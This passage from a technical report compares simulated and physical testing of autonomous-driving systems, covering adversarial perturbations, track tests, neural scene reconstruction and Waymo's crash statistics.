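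They then used the same program in both settings to disturb the camera images while the car was driving. Each network drove one lap in each of 95 conditions (19 kinds of disturbance at five strengths). Each network also drove another 12 laps per setting with an adversarial perturbation designed to steer the car in the wrong direction. The table combines the results for the three networks and counts every lap in which the car left the track, even briefly.

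| Disturbance | Failed in simulation | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45 of 60 (75%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Blur | 54 of 75 (72%) | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| Fog, frost, snow and rain effects | 56 of 60 (93%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 27 of 45 (60%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Lower image quality | 15 of 45 (33%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| All of the above | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |
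| Adversarial perturbation | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

The overall failure rates of 69 and 72 per cent are close partly because opposite errors cancel out. The simulator underestimated the effect of brightness, contrast and colour changes by 24 percentage points and overestimated the effect of lower image quality by 11. Failures were also milder in simulation, where the car left the track without recovering in 53 per cent of the disturbed laps, compared with 67 per cent for the physical car.

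The simulator overstated how often adversarial perturbations cause failures. Stocco and colleagues think the natural variation in physical images weakens a perturbation, while clean simulated images are easier to attack. Most of the difference comes from one network, Chauffeur, which failed 8 of 12 laps in simulation and none on the physical track. Software added the perturbation to the images, and a printed patch would lose further strength through changes in light, angle and distance.

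Each condition had only one lap per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences. The simulated and physical versions of a network were also trained on different images, so the comparison measures the combined effect of sensors, motion and training.

A later experiment separated sensors from motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a similar small car with a camera and a depth sensor. They tested a modular and an end-to-end agent in four set-ups:

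1. Both the car and its sensor data were simulated.
2. The physical car drove, but the agent received simulated sensor data. This is a vehicle-in-the-loop test.
3. The physical car drove with its own sensors, and software added virtual obstacles to the readings (mixed reality).
4. The car, its sensors and the obstacles were all physical.

The same car drove in the vehicle-in-the-loop and fully physical tests, so its mechanics cannot explain any difference in how the agent drove. The researchers found that sensor differences affected driving behaviour more than differences in the car's motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the fully physical tests, which makes it attractive for testing dangerous situations, since a car can brake for a virtual child using mostly real sensor data.

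These tests took place indoors at low speed, where a car rarely loses grip. The order of importance could differ for a full-size car that brakes hard on a wet road. Lambertenghi and Weissl note more generally in their review that physical tests with scaled cars do not by themselves show that a result applies to full-size vehicles.

### Vehicle motion: R-CARLA

Racing is a harder test of a simulator's physics. In *R-CARLA*, Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) replaced CARLA's vehicle physics with a model that includes tyre forces, but kept its sensor simulation. They compared the original and modified simulators with laps by a half-size gokart and a 1:10-scale racing car. The vehicles located themselves with lidar and followed a planned racing line.

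A simple vehicle model assumes that a car goes exactly where its wheels point. The new model calculates how far it slides. The sideways speed v_y changes according to

dv_y/dt = (F_f · cos δ + F_r) / m − r · v_x

where F_f and F_r are the sideways forces on the front and rear tyres, δ is the steering angle, m the mass, r the rate at which the car turns and v_x its forward speed. When the tyres reach their limit, the forces stop growing and the car runs wide.

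With CARLA's standard physics, the gokart's simulated lap time differed from the physical one by 5.48 seconds. The new model reduced this error to 1.03 seconds. The error in the largest distance from the racing line fell from 1.12 to 0.73 metres, but the error in the average distance fell only from 0.21 to 0.18 metres. A simulated car can therefore have nearly the right lap time and still take a noticeably different path. The standard physics could not simulate the smaller car because CARLA's wheel and suspension settings do not work at that size.

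The paper also reports that the gap in sensor simulation shrank by about 81 per cent. However, this figure comes from comparing runs in which the small car estimated its position from simulated lidar with runs in which the simulator gave it its exact position, not from comparing two sensor models. Estimating the position brought the small car's simulated lap times closer to its real ones on all three tracks, but it raised the gokart's lap-time error from 0.46 to 1.03 seconds.

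The size of these errors does not carry over to city driving. CARLA's standard physics is designed for ordinary cars, and a gokart on a racing line is hard for it to simulate. The experiments also had no pedestrians or city traffic. A tester can still use the same method for city driving, replacing the physics model and checking it against a physical vehicle.

Grip also matters in a city when a car has to brake hard. In the earlier crosswalk example, a simulated car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres. If the road is wet and the physical car manages only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres. The physical car would still be travelling at about 27 km/h at the point where the simulated car stopped. The same error in the physics model might never show up at normal speeds with gentle braking.

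### Simulated failures restaged with a full-size car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a physical test track, GoMentum Station in Concord, California, to test failures found in simulation. They had scanned part of the site to build a digital twin in the LGSVL simulator. The test car was a Lincoln MKZ saloon with lidar and cameras, driven by version 3.5 of Baidu's open driving software Apollo.

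In the scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The pedestrian always walked at 1 metre per second. Three parameters varied:

- the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car);
- the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres);
- the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

The safety requirement was that the car's centre stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 metres away is very close if they are in front of the car. A pedestrian beside the car at that distance is still about 1.5 metres from its side, so not every violation was a near miss.

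A program drew 1,294 combinations at random, and 2 per cent of them were unsafe in the simulator. The researchers selected seven of these for the track: two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe cases close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The table gives the smallest distance between car and pedestrian in each run, and a distance below 2.5 metres is unsafe.

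| Case | Simulation (m) | Track runs (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly edged forward while the dummy hesitated, and eventually hit it. The result for all 23 runs follows.

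| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The simulation results clearly helped predict safety on the track. Track runs of cases classed as unsafe in simulation were about nine times as likely to be unsafe as runs of the other cases (62.5 against 6.7 per cent). If all the runs were independent, chance would produce an association this strong less than 1 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.009).

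In the table, 3 of the 8 runs that were unsafe in simulation were safe on the track, a false-alarm rate of 37.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 9 to 76 per cent). Of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, 1 was unsafe on the track, a miss rate of 6.7 per cent (about 0.2 to 32 per cent). Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 8 runs repeat only two cases and the 15 repeat only five.

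A low miss rate can still leave many unsafe cases undetected, because most cases are safe in simulation. About 26 of the 1,294 cases were unsafe in simulation. If the track results held for all 1,294, about 16 of those 26 would be unsafe on the track, as would about 85 of the 1,268 cases that were safe in simulation. The real number is probably lower than 85, since Fremont and colleagues deliberately included passes that were close to failures. None of the five runs of S1 and S2 was unsafe, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

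More track runs would narrow these ranges with moderate effort. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. If the true miss rate were 10 per cent, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 runs, or roughly a working week for the same team. These runs would cover only one type of encounter at one intersection and would have to be spread over many different cases.

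### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Repeated track runs of the same case often differed more from one another than from the simulation. In M2, for instance, the smallest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres. This variation was partly due to the track equipment. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Mismatches between simulation and track can therefore come from the track test as well as from the simulator.

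To correct for this, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using dynamic time warping, which here gives roughly the average distance between two paths after allowing for differences in timing. The simulated paths were 0.9 to 1.4 metres from the physical one on average, but only 0.2 to 0.4 metres from one another.

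The simulated car turned more sharply than the physical one, possibly because the simulator's model of vehicle motion did not fully reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope. The researchers also list sparser lidar data, synthetic camera images and different computer hardware as possible causes, but they did not measure the effect of each. The five simulations differed even though LGSVL is deterministic, so some of the variation must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. When results vary between runs, passing a simulated test once is weak evidence that the car would pass on the physical track.

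Recordings from the track suggest why the six unsafe runs happened. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth, a collision, happened because Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This diagnosis covers only the track runs. The simulated failures may have had different causes, even where both tests ended in a collision, so a repair that prevents the collision in simulation may not prevent it on the track.

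### Adversarial signs on commercial cars

The patch experiments in CARLA used research agents and mostly gave the attacker the vision network's parameters. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently mislead a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In later tests on several car models, attacks worked much less well.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The researchers chose the cars from a list of five popular models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they used. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from recognising the signs. Since they had no access to the cars'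 software, they optimised the stickers on two public object detectors.

The tests covered three published attack methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign type, for a total of 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the right time. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

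In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when these attacks were transferred to a network the attacker had no access to.

| Attack method | Success reported in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
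|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 runs (10%) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 runs (10%) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 runs |

The reported success rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest rate but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest but worked every time in one combination. This gap is mostly between research networks and the complete systems in commercial cars, rather than between simulation and reality, because the original papers had also shown physical attacks. Even a perfect simulator would not close the gap if the tester ran the wrong driving software in it.

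Wang and colleagues suggest memory as one reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is

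P(hidden) = pⁿ

An attack that works 90 per cent of the time hides the sign through ten such moments in only 35 per cent of cases. For an attack that makes a car see a sign where there is none, memory has the opposite effect:

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here, a 10 per cent success rate per moment produces a false sign in 65 per cent of cases. In the CARLA experiment with a patch split between two pedestrians, SimLingo stopped only after seeing the false stop sign repeatedly. A car that remembers signs might need to see it only once, but the commercial tests did not include false signs.

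Differences between the cars' vision networks must also have affected the result, because memory does not explain all of it. All six stop-sign attacks failed against the one car model that had no memory of the signs, and the only model on which any attack worked did have a memory.

The slow speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has more chances to recognise the sign at least once. Three failed attacks in one combination are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, though the same result in 28 combinations makes a high general rate very unlikely. The test measured only what the car displayed, so it does not show whether a car would have driven through a stop sign.

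### Recent work with full-size vehicles

A stronger comparison would put the same full-size car and software through many matched tests in both settings, repeating each test several times. Recent projects provide some of the tools for this. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test vehicle on a test bench. A digital twin in CARLA copies the vehicle's steering, acceleration and braking, and simulated cars and pedestrians can be added around the twin. The set-up includes real vehicle hardware but does not expose it to real road surfaces, weather or people.

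*DrivIng* (2026) combines recordings from an 18-kilometre public route with a copy of the route in CARLA. Its software can place a similar vehicle model at the same position and time as each recorded road user. A tester can then compare a physical camera image or lidar scan directly with the simulated one, which is well suited to measuring how simulated sensor data differs from real data. In an exact replay, however, other road users cannot respond to the car under test, so a closed-loop comparison needs the dataset's interactive mode.

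Fremont and colleagues' 23 runs from 2020 remain unusually direct evidence of whether failures found in simulation also occur with a full-size car. The driving software they tested, Apollo 3.5, dates from January 2019, and such software has changed a lot since then. The error rates from these runs should not be applied to CARLA 1.0 or to current end-to-end agents.

### Rankings, failure types and failure rates

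Of the results from simulation, rankings of agents have the best support from physical tests, though the evidence comes from small cars. In the *Mind the Gap!* experiments, DAVE-2 performed best on disturbed images in both simulated and physical tests, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch. Under adversarial perturbations, the order by average severity of failure was Chauffeur, Epoch, DAVE-2 in both. Three networks would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so the two matches together are suggestive but not conclusive.

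The simulation predicted the order of the networks better than the differences between them. In simulation, DAVE-2 completed 38 of the 95 disturbed laps and Epoch completed 18. On the physical track, they completed 29 and 23, so DAVE-2's lead shrank from 20 laps to 6. If two agents are only a few points apart on a CARLA benchmark, their order could easily be reversed on the road.

Some types of failure recur across simulators or between simulation and physical tests. PeVi missed pedestrians at high speed in both simulators, and the Lincoln had unsafe encounters with a hesitating pedestrian in both simulated and physical tests. But the simulator understated how badly changes in brightness and contrast would affect the small car, and most of the sign attacks had no effect on commercial cars. A simulated failure is best treated as a hypothesis about a weakness, which a physical test can confirm.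 The hypothesis is stronger if the failure also appears in a second simulator and does not depend on one parameter having an exact value.

Failure rates transfer least well from simulation to reality, because every difference between the two affects them. For example, 2 per cent of cases in Fremont and colleagues' simulation were unsafe, but that figure depends on the ranges they chose for the pedestrian's timing. It would not be the rate on real roads even if the simulator had modelled the car and the intersection perfectly.

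Simulation can still help testers decide which physical tests to run, even among those the simulated car has passed. Stocco and colleagues looked at 86 conditions in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track. The physical car failed in 25 of them (29 per cent). They selected the 42 conditions in which the network's steering predictions were more uncertain in the simulator. Running only these on the physical track would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures and saved about half of the work. The four missed failures were all severe, with the car leaving the track and not returning.

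## Reconstructed and AI-generated scenes as a way to add realism

In the small-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, differences in sensor data affected driving more than differences in vehicle motion did. An obvious remedy is to make simulated images look more like real ones, which can be done in three main ways. Neural reconstruction learns a 3D scene from a recorded drive and can then render it from new viewpoints. Restyling uses a generative model to redraw images that CARLA has produced. A driving world model generates the camera images itself while the car drives.

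### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Recent systems mostly use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a line out from the camera and mixes the blobs it meets, from front to back. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, a simulator built on this method, give the formula

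C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour and αᵢ the opacity of the i-th blob. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first supplies 60 per cent of the pixel's colour and the second 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.4). Whatever lies behind them supplies the rest.

NuRec is the reconstruction software of the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes the process:

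1. A car records camera images, lidar points and its own position.
2. Software marks the moving objects with boxes and divides the scene into layers for the background, road, vehicles, pedestrians and sky.
3. The program places the first blobs, for example at the lidar points.
4. It renders the scene from the recorded camera positions, compares the result with the recorded images, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference.
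5. During a test, it renders the scene from wherever the ego vehicle is, and the simulator can move, remove or add other road users.

With six cameras and one graphics card, NuRec takes about 18 minutes to reconstruct a scene and then renders 100 full-HD images per second. A newer version is faster because a trained network outputs the blobs directly. It reconstructs 10 to 20 seconds of driving in about 1.5 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec*.

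### Restyling CARLA's images

To restyle a drive, a tester runs it in CARLA and saves the images. Cosmos Transfer1, a generative model from NVIDIA, then redraws the sequence according to a text prompt such as "heavy snow at dusk". One drive can become many videos with different weather, lighting, buildings and vehicles.

The model redraws the images after the drive is over, so the agent cannot respond to what they show. In Rubloff's (2026) interview *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that the Cosmos models then available generated a clip of perhaps 10 or 20 seconds and could not change it in response to a driving agent. Restyled videos therefore suit training and open-loop tests, such as checking whether a perception network still finds a pedestrian in snow.

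### Generating the scene during the drive

OmniDreams, a world model that NVIDIA presented in 2026, generates only a few frames at a time, so the agent's decisions can affect the next ones. It is a version of Cosmos with further training on 21,000 hours of driving. The cycle has four steps:

1. The driving agent sends its action to AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulation program.
2. AlpaSim calculates the new position of the ego vehicle and updates the scene.
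3. OmniDreams receives an abstract description of this scene, a text prompt and a memory of earlier frames.
4. It generates the next few frames and returns them to the agent.

A world model can produce things that are hard to reconstruct, such as a snowstorm, a mattress on a car roof, or the view down a side street that the recording car drove past. NVIDIA demonstrates these in videos, along with drives that last several minutes with no obvious visual breakdown.

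It also measured how well standard detection networks work on generated frames from 1,000 clips kept out of training. On scales from 0 to 1, the real-time version scored 0.400 for vehicles and 0.828 for lane lines, slightly better than a slower version that generates whole clips at once (0.378 and 0.823). The comparison shows that the real-time version lost no quality, but it has no score for the original recordings, so it doesn't show how much harder vehicles are to detect in generated frames than in real ones.

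### What CARLA includes

CARLA has supported NuRec and Cosmos Transfer1 since version 0.9.16. According to CARLA's guide, CARLA supplies the map and the road users in a NuRec replay, while a separate NuRec program renders the camera images. The installer downloads 1.52 terabytes of prepared scenes. The replay script can save images from both NuRec's and CARLA's cameras during the same drive, so a tester can run a perception network on both sets and compare its outputs.

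In CARLA 1.0, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super can also drive through these scenes in closed loop. It belongs to a family of end-to-end agents that output a planned path with a written explanation. It can also drive on CARLA's own maps, so researchers could compare the same agent in hand-built and reconstructed surroundings. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that did better in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the latter of which has 10 billion.

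According to the CARLA project, NVIDIA sponsors CARLA's development. NVIDIA also supplies the reconstruction software, the restyling model and the driving model. Much of the published evidence for these tools therefore comes from NVIDIA itself.

### Control, ground truth and distance from the recorded path

| Kind of scene | What the tester controls | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
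| Hand-built CARLA scene | Everything | Exact | Looks artificial |
| Reconstruction | Viewpoint and objects | Estimated from the recording | Degrades away from the recorded path |
| Restyled CARLA video | CARLA scene and text prompt | Exact for the original images only | Agent cannot respond to it |
| World model | Scene description and text prompt | Exact for the description only | Can change or invent objects |

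Reconstructions degrade away from the recorded path because the recording shows the scene only from positions the car passed through. If a lane marking is 10 metres ahead but the program has placed its blobs 12 metres ahead on the same line of sight, the image looks right from the recorded position. From three metres to the side, the marking appears about 20 pixels out of place with CARLA's default camera settings. Images from other points along the path reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

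Zhou and colleagues measured this effect for the road surface in four recordings. They used the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The distance was 0.039 for views between the recorded positions and 0.196 for views shifted sideways and slightly turned. When they removed the part of their method that keeps the road flat, individual images along the path came slightly closer to the recorded ones, but the distance for shifted views rose to 0.249. A developer who compared the two versions only on images along the original path would have chosen the worse simulator.

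Recordings often don't show the far side of a passing car. HUGSIM therefore adds vehicles that were photographed from all sides. NuRec has a generative tool that builds complete objects from a few views, so the parts hidden in those views are guesses.

The AlpaSim challenge, a public competition, deals with the problem by confining the ego vehicle to 4 metres on each side of the recorded path, which leaves room for about one lane change but not for a wrong turn (*Argus*, 2026). Scenes last about 20 seconds on one competition track and 5.5 on the other, so the test gives little information about errors that build up over a long drive. The challenge is stricter than CARLA's synchronous mode in one respect. According to KE:SAI, agents must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds.

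The other road users in the challenge repeat their recorded movements, as *Lao Siji* (2026) notes for the 20-second track. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it, which could inflate collision rates. In NVIDIA's own AlpaSim test, Alpamayo 1.5 had collisions in 6.9 per cent of 574 scenes, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points. If traffic replayed the recording there too, the test setup may have caused many of these collisions.

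Li Auto reduces both problems by letting the car follow its recorded path until shortly before the moment of interest. The agent takes over only then, so it has less time to drift from the recording.

### NeuroNCAP: crash scenarios in reconstructed streets

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used reconstructions to test situations too dangerous to stage on a road. It used NeRF, which stores the scene in a neural network rather than in blobs. The researchers took 14 recordings of city driving, removed the moving traffic, and put one vehicle back in, on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The added vehicle was either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. Without evasive action, the two would collide after about four seconds.

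The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small variations. They tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from detected objects. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that brakes when the same agents' perception detects anything in the car's path less than two seconds ahead. The table gives collision rates in per cent.

| Driver | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
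|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with UniAD's perception | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Simple rule with VAD's perception | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |

The simple rule's results show that the perception networks usually detected the stationary vehicle in the rendered images. UniAD and VAD mostly hit it anyway, so the fault was in their planning. The rule failed every time in the head-on scenarios because braking could only reduce the impact.

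Ljungbergh and colleagues also replayed the original drives with real and with rendered images. With rendered images, UniAD's detection score barely changed (from 0.490 to 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths after three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 metres for VAD. These small differences support using rendered images near the recorded path, but the comparison was open-loop.

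There are no physical test results to compare with NeuroNCAP's collision rates. The simulator left out pedestrians, rain, tyre grip and control delays, and the other vehicle never reacted. The results are best read as evidence of a planning fault in these two agents, not as an estimate of how often they would crash.

The benchmark also scores agents, giving 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for reducing the speed of impact. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 for a later agent in head-on scenarios, the best result at the time. The simple rule scored about 1.8 even though it crashed every time, so a higher score does not necessarily mean many more avoided collisions.

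### Does realism improve the prediction of real driving?

A direct test of added realism must run the same agent on a physical street, in an ordinary simulation of that street, and in a more realistic one. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with parked cars and three bends. A version of DAVE-2 steered a Volkswagen Passat from camera images, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

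The researchers used a recording of the street to build a CARLA scene with the road and the parked cars. The network received CARLA's own images in three runs and images rendered with Gaussian splatting in another three. CARLA moved the car in all six runs.

| Measure | Physical street | Splatted images | Plain CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route covered | 100% | 100% | 20 to 23% |
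| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | No figure |

In plain CARLA, the car left the road twice and hit another car once. A tester with only this version would have wrongly concluded that the network could not drive the street. More realistic images removed this false alarm in a closed-loop test with a full-size car for comparison.

The evidence is still thin. The difference between three successes in three runs and none in three is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.1). Jannussi and colleagues list roadside objects as future work, so the plain scene was probably barer than a carefully built CARLA street. The splatted version was also an inaccurate copy, since the simulated car was outside the corridor for two thirds of the drive, by half a metre on average.

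The physical car also never failed, so the experiment shows that realism can prevent false alarms but could not test for false confidence. Testing for that would require streets or conditions in which the physical car sometimes fails.

NVIDIA found that OmniDreams and NuRec ranked four driving agents in the same order over 501 scenes, with the traffic and physics unchanged. The best was an agent that NVIDIA had developed from OmniDreams itself. The other three were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, which ranked in that order, as most people would have guessed. NVIDIA treats NuRec as a good substitute for reality near the recorded path, but the result doesn't show that a road test would give the same ranking.

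Li Auto checks its reconstructions by letting its software drive a recorded scene again. If the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, engineers treat the difference as a sign that the reconstruction introduced an error. The company also compares simulated and real behaviour across groups of similar events, such as high-speed cut-ins, and prefers software versions that better reproduce real behaviour over those that only improve image quality. The article gives no success rate for these checks.

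### How much a better simulator can save on road tests

Even an imperfect simulator can make road tests more informative if its results rise and fall with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how to calculate the benefit. Suppose a tester has n scenes with both a road result F and a simulated result G, and k further scenes with only a simulated result G′. The estimate of average performance on the road is

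μ̂ = average of (F − β·G) over the n scenes + average of (β·G′) over the k scenes

If the simulated scores for the n scenes are higher than those for the k scenes, the road tests probably happened to include easier scenes, and the formula lowers the estimate. The number β sets the size of this correction. With the best β, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)) · Var(F)

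where ρ is the correlation between simulated and road results. The following table applies the formula to 100 road drives and 10,000 additional simulated ones.

| Correlation ρ | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of road drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 194 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 505 |

Simulation adds little to track testing unless simulated and physical outcomes are highly correlated. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs, the correlation was about 0.61, at which adding simulation would make 100 track runs worth about 157. This estimate is rough and comes from seven repeated cases and a conventional simulator. To judge whether reconstruction is worth the effort, a tester could calculate the correlation for the same road drives with conventional and reconstructed images and see whether reconstruction raises it.

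NVIDIA advertises that AlpaSim reduces the variance of important road measurements by up to 83 per cent. Under the formula, this best case requires a correlation of at least 0.91. The method also assumes the additional scenes come from the same mix as the road drives. Luo and colleagues add that rare, extreme results and known types of failure need separate tests.

### Adversarial patches in rendered scenes

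A patch works only if its pattern reaches the agent's cameras largely intact, so a renderer can weaken an attack regardless of how robust the agent is. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, CARLA's lighting alone made a patch fail until they corrected for its effect on colour. Neural renderers could change a patch more, but this is inferred from how they work, not from patch tests.

In a reconstruction, a patch from the recording becomes a group of blobs, which may blur its fine detail. Testers can avoid this by adding the patch afterwards, but many systems also use a generative model to clean up the rendered images. NVIDIA and Li Auto report that one such model, Harmonizer, visibly improves the images but usually lowers both measured image quality and performance on tasks that use them. Additional training on images from the target cameras can correct this. Harmonizer evidently changes details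 that matter to other networks, and these may include adversarial patterns. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best defence for LMDrive was a network that removed noise from images, so a clean-up model could act as a similar defence without the tester knowing.

An exact adversarial patch is also hard to reproduce in a world model such as OmniDreams. The text prompt can describe a poster but cannot specify every pixel, so the patch would have to enter through the earlier frames that the model receives. If the patch is small and distant in those frames, the model has to generate the missing detail as the car approaches. By the time the patch is large enough to affect the agent, much of its pattern may come from the model rather than the attacker.

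A tester can find where an attack failed by running the target network on the rendered frames, then on the same frames with the original patch pasted in directly. If only the pasted version misleads the network, the renderer has weakened the patch. If both versions mislead the network but the car drives normally, another part of the agent has prevented the error from affecting the driving. When an attack succeeds, the tester needs to compare it with the no-patch and random-noise controls that Wong and colleagues used, with the same renderer each time, because visual errors in a rendered scene can also cause bad driving.

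## How companies and regulators use simulation, and what road records show

CARLA's users can read the simulator's code and repeat one another's tests. Companies that operate driverless cars mainly use private simulators, which outsiders cannot run. To check these cars, the public relies mostly on crash reports, official investigations and the companies' own statements.

### Private simulators

The robotaxi company Waymo has published more about its methods than most. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Some of this simulation runs inside a driving world model. Waymo considers replays of recorded traffic insufficient.

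A company's private simulator has two advantages over CARLA. First, the company can use its own driving data. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, which gives its engineers many real encounters to recreate and real behaviour to compare with simulated behaviour. Second, the company has to imitate only its own sensors and vehicles, and it can check each simulated reading against a recording from the same equipment. CARLA's sensor models are generic, so a tester has to fit them to a particular car. These advantages help the company find out whether its simulator is accurate, but they do not prove that it is. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because they have neither the simulator nor the driving software.

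Waymo also uses an AI "critic" to look for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo says that without this separate critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", although the company built both systems.

A separate safety layer on the car checks whether each path the main software proposes respects physical limits and traffic laws. Its role is similar to that of the rules that kept TCP and NEAT in their lanes when patches misled their networks. A simulation without this layer would test a different driving agent from the one on the road.

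### Waymo's road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's published safety data. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are approximate and are calculated from the published reductions.

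| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes, the reduction is between 84 and 97 per cent if the figures for human drivers are right, which is harder to establish.

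The human crash rates come from police records, and people do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably favours the human drivers in the comparison.

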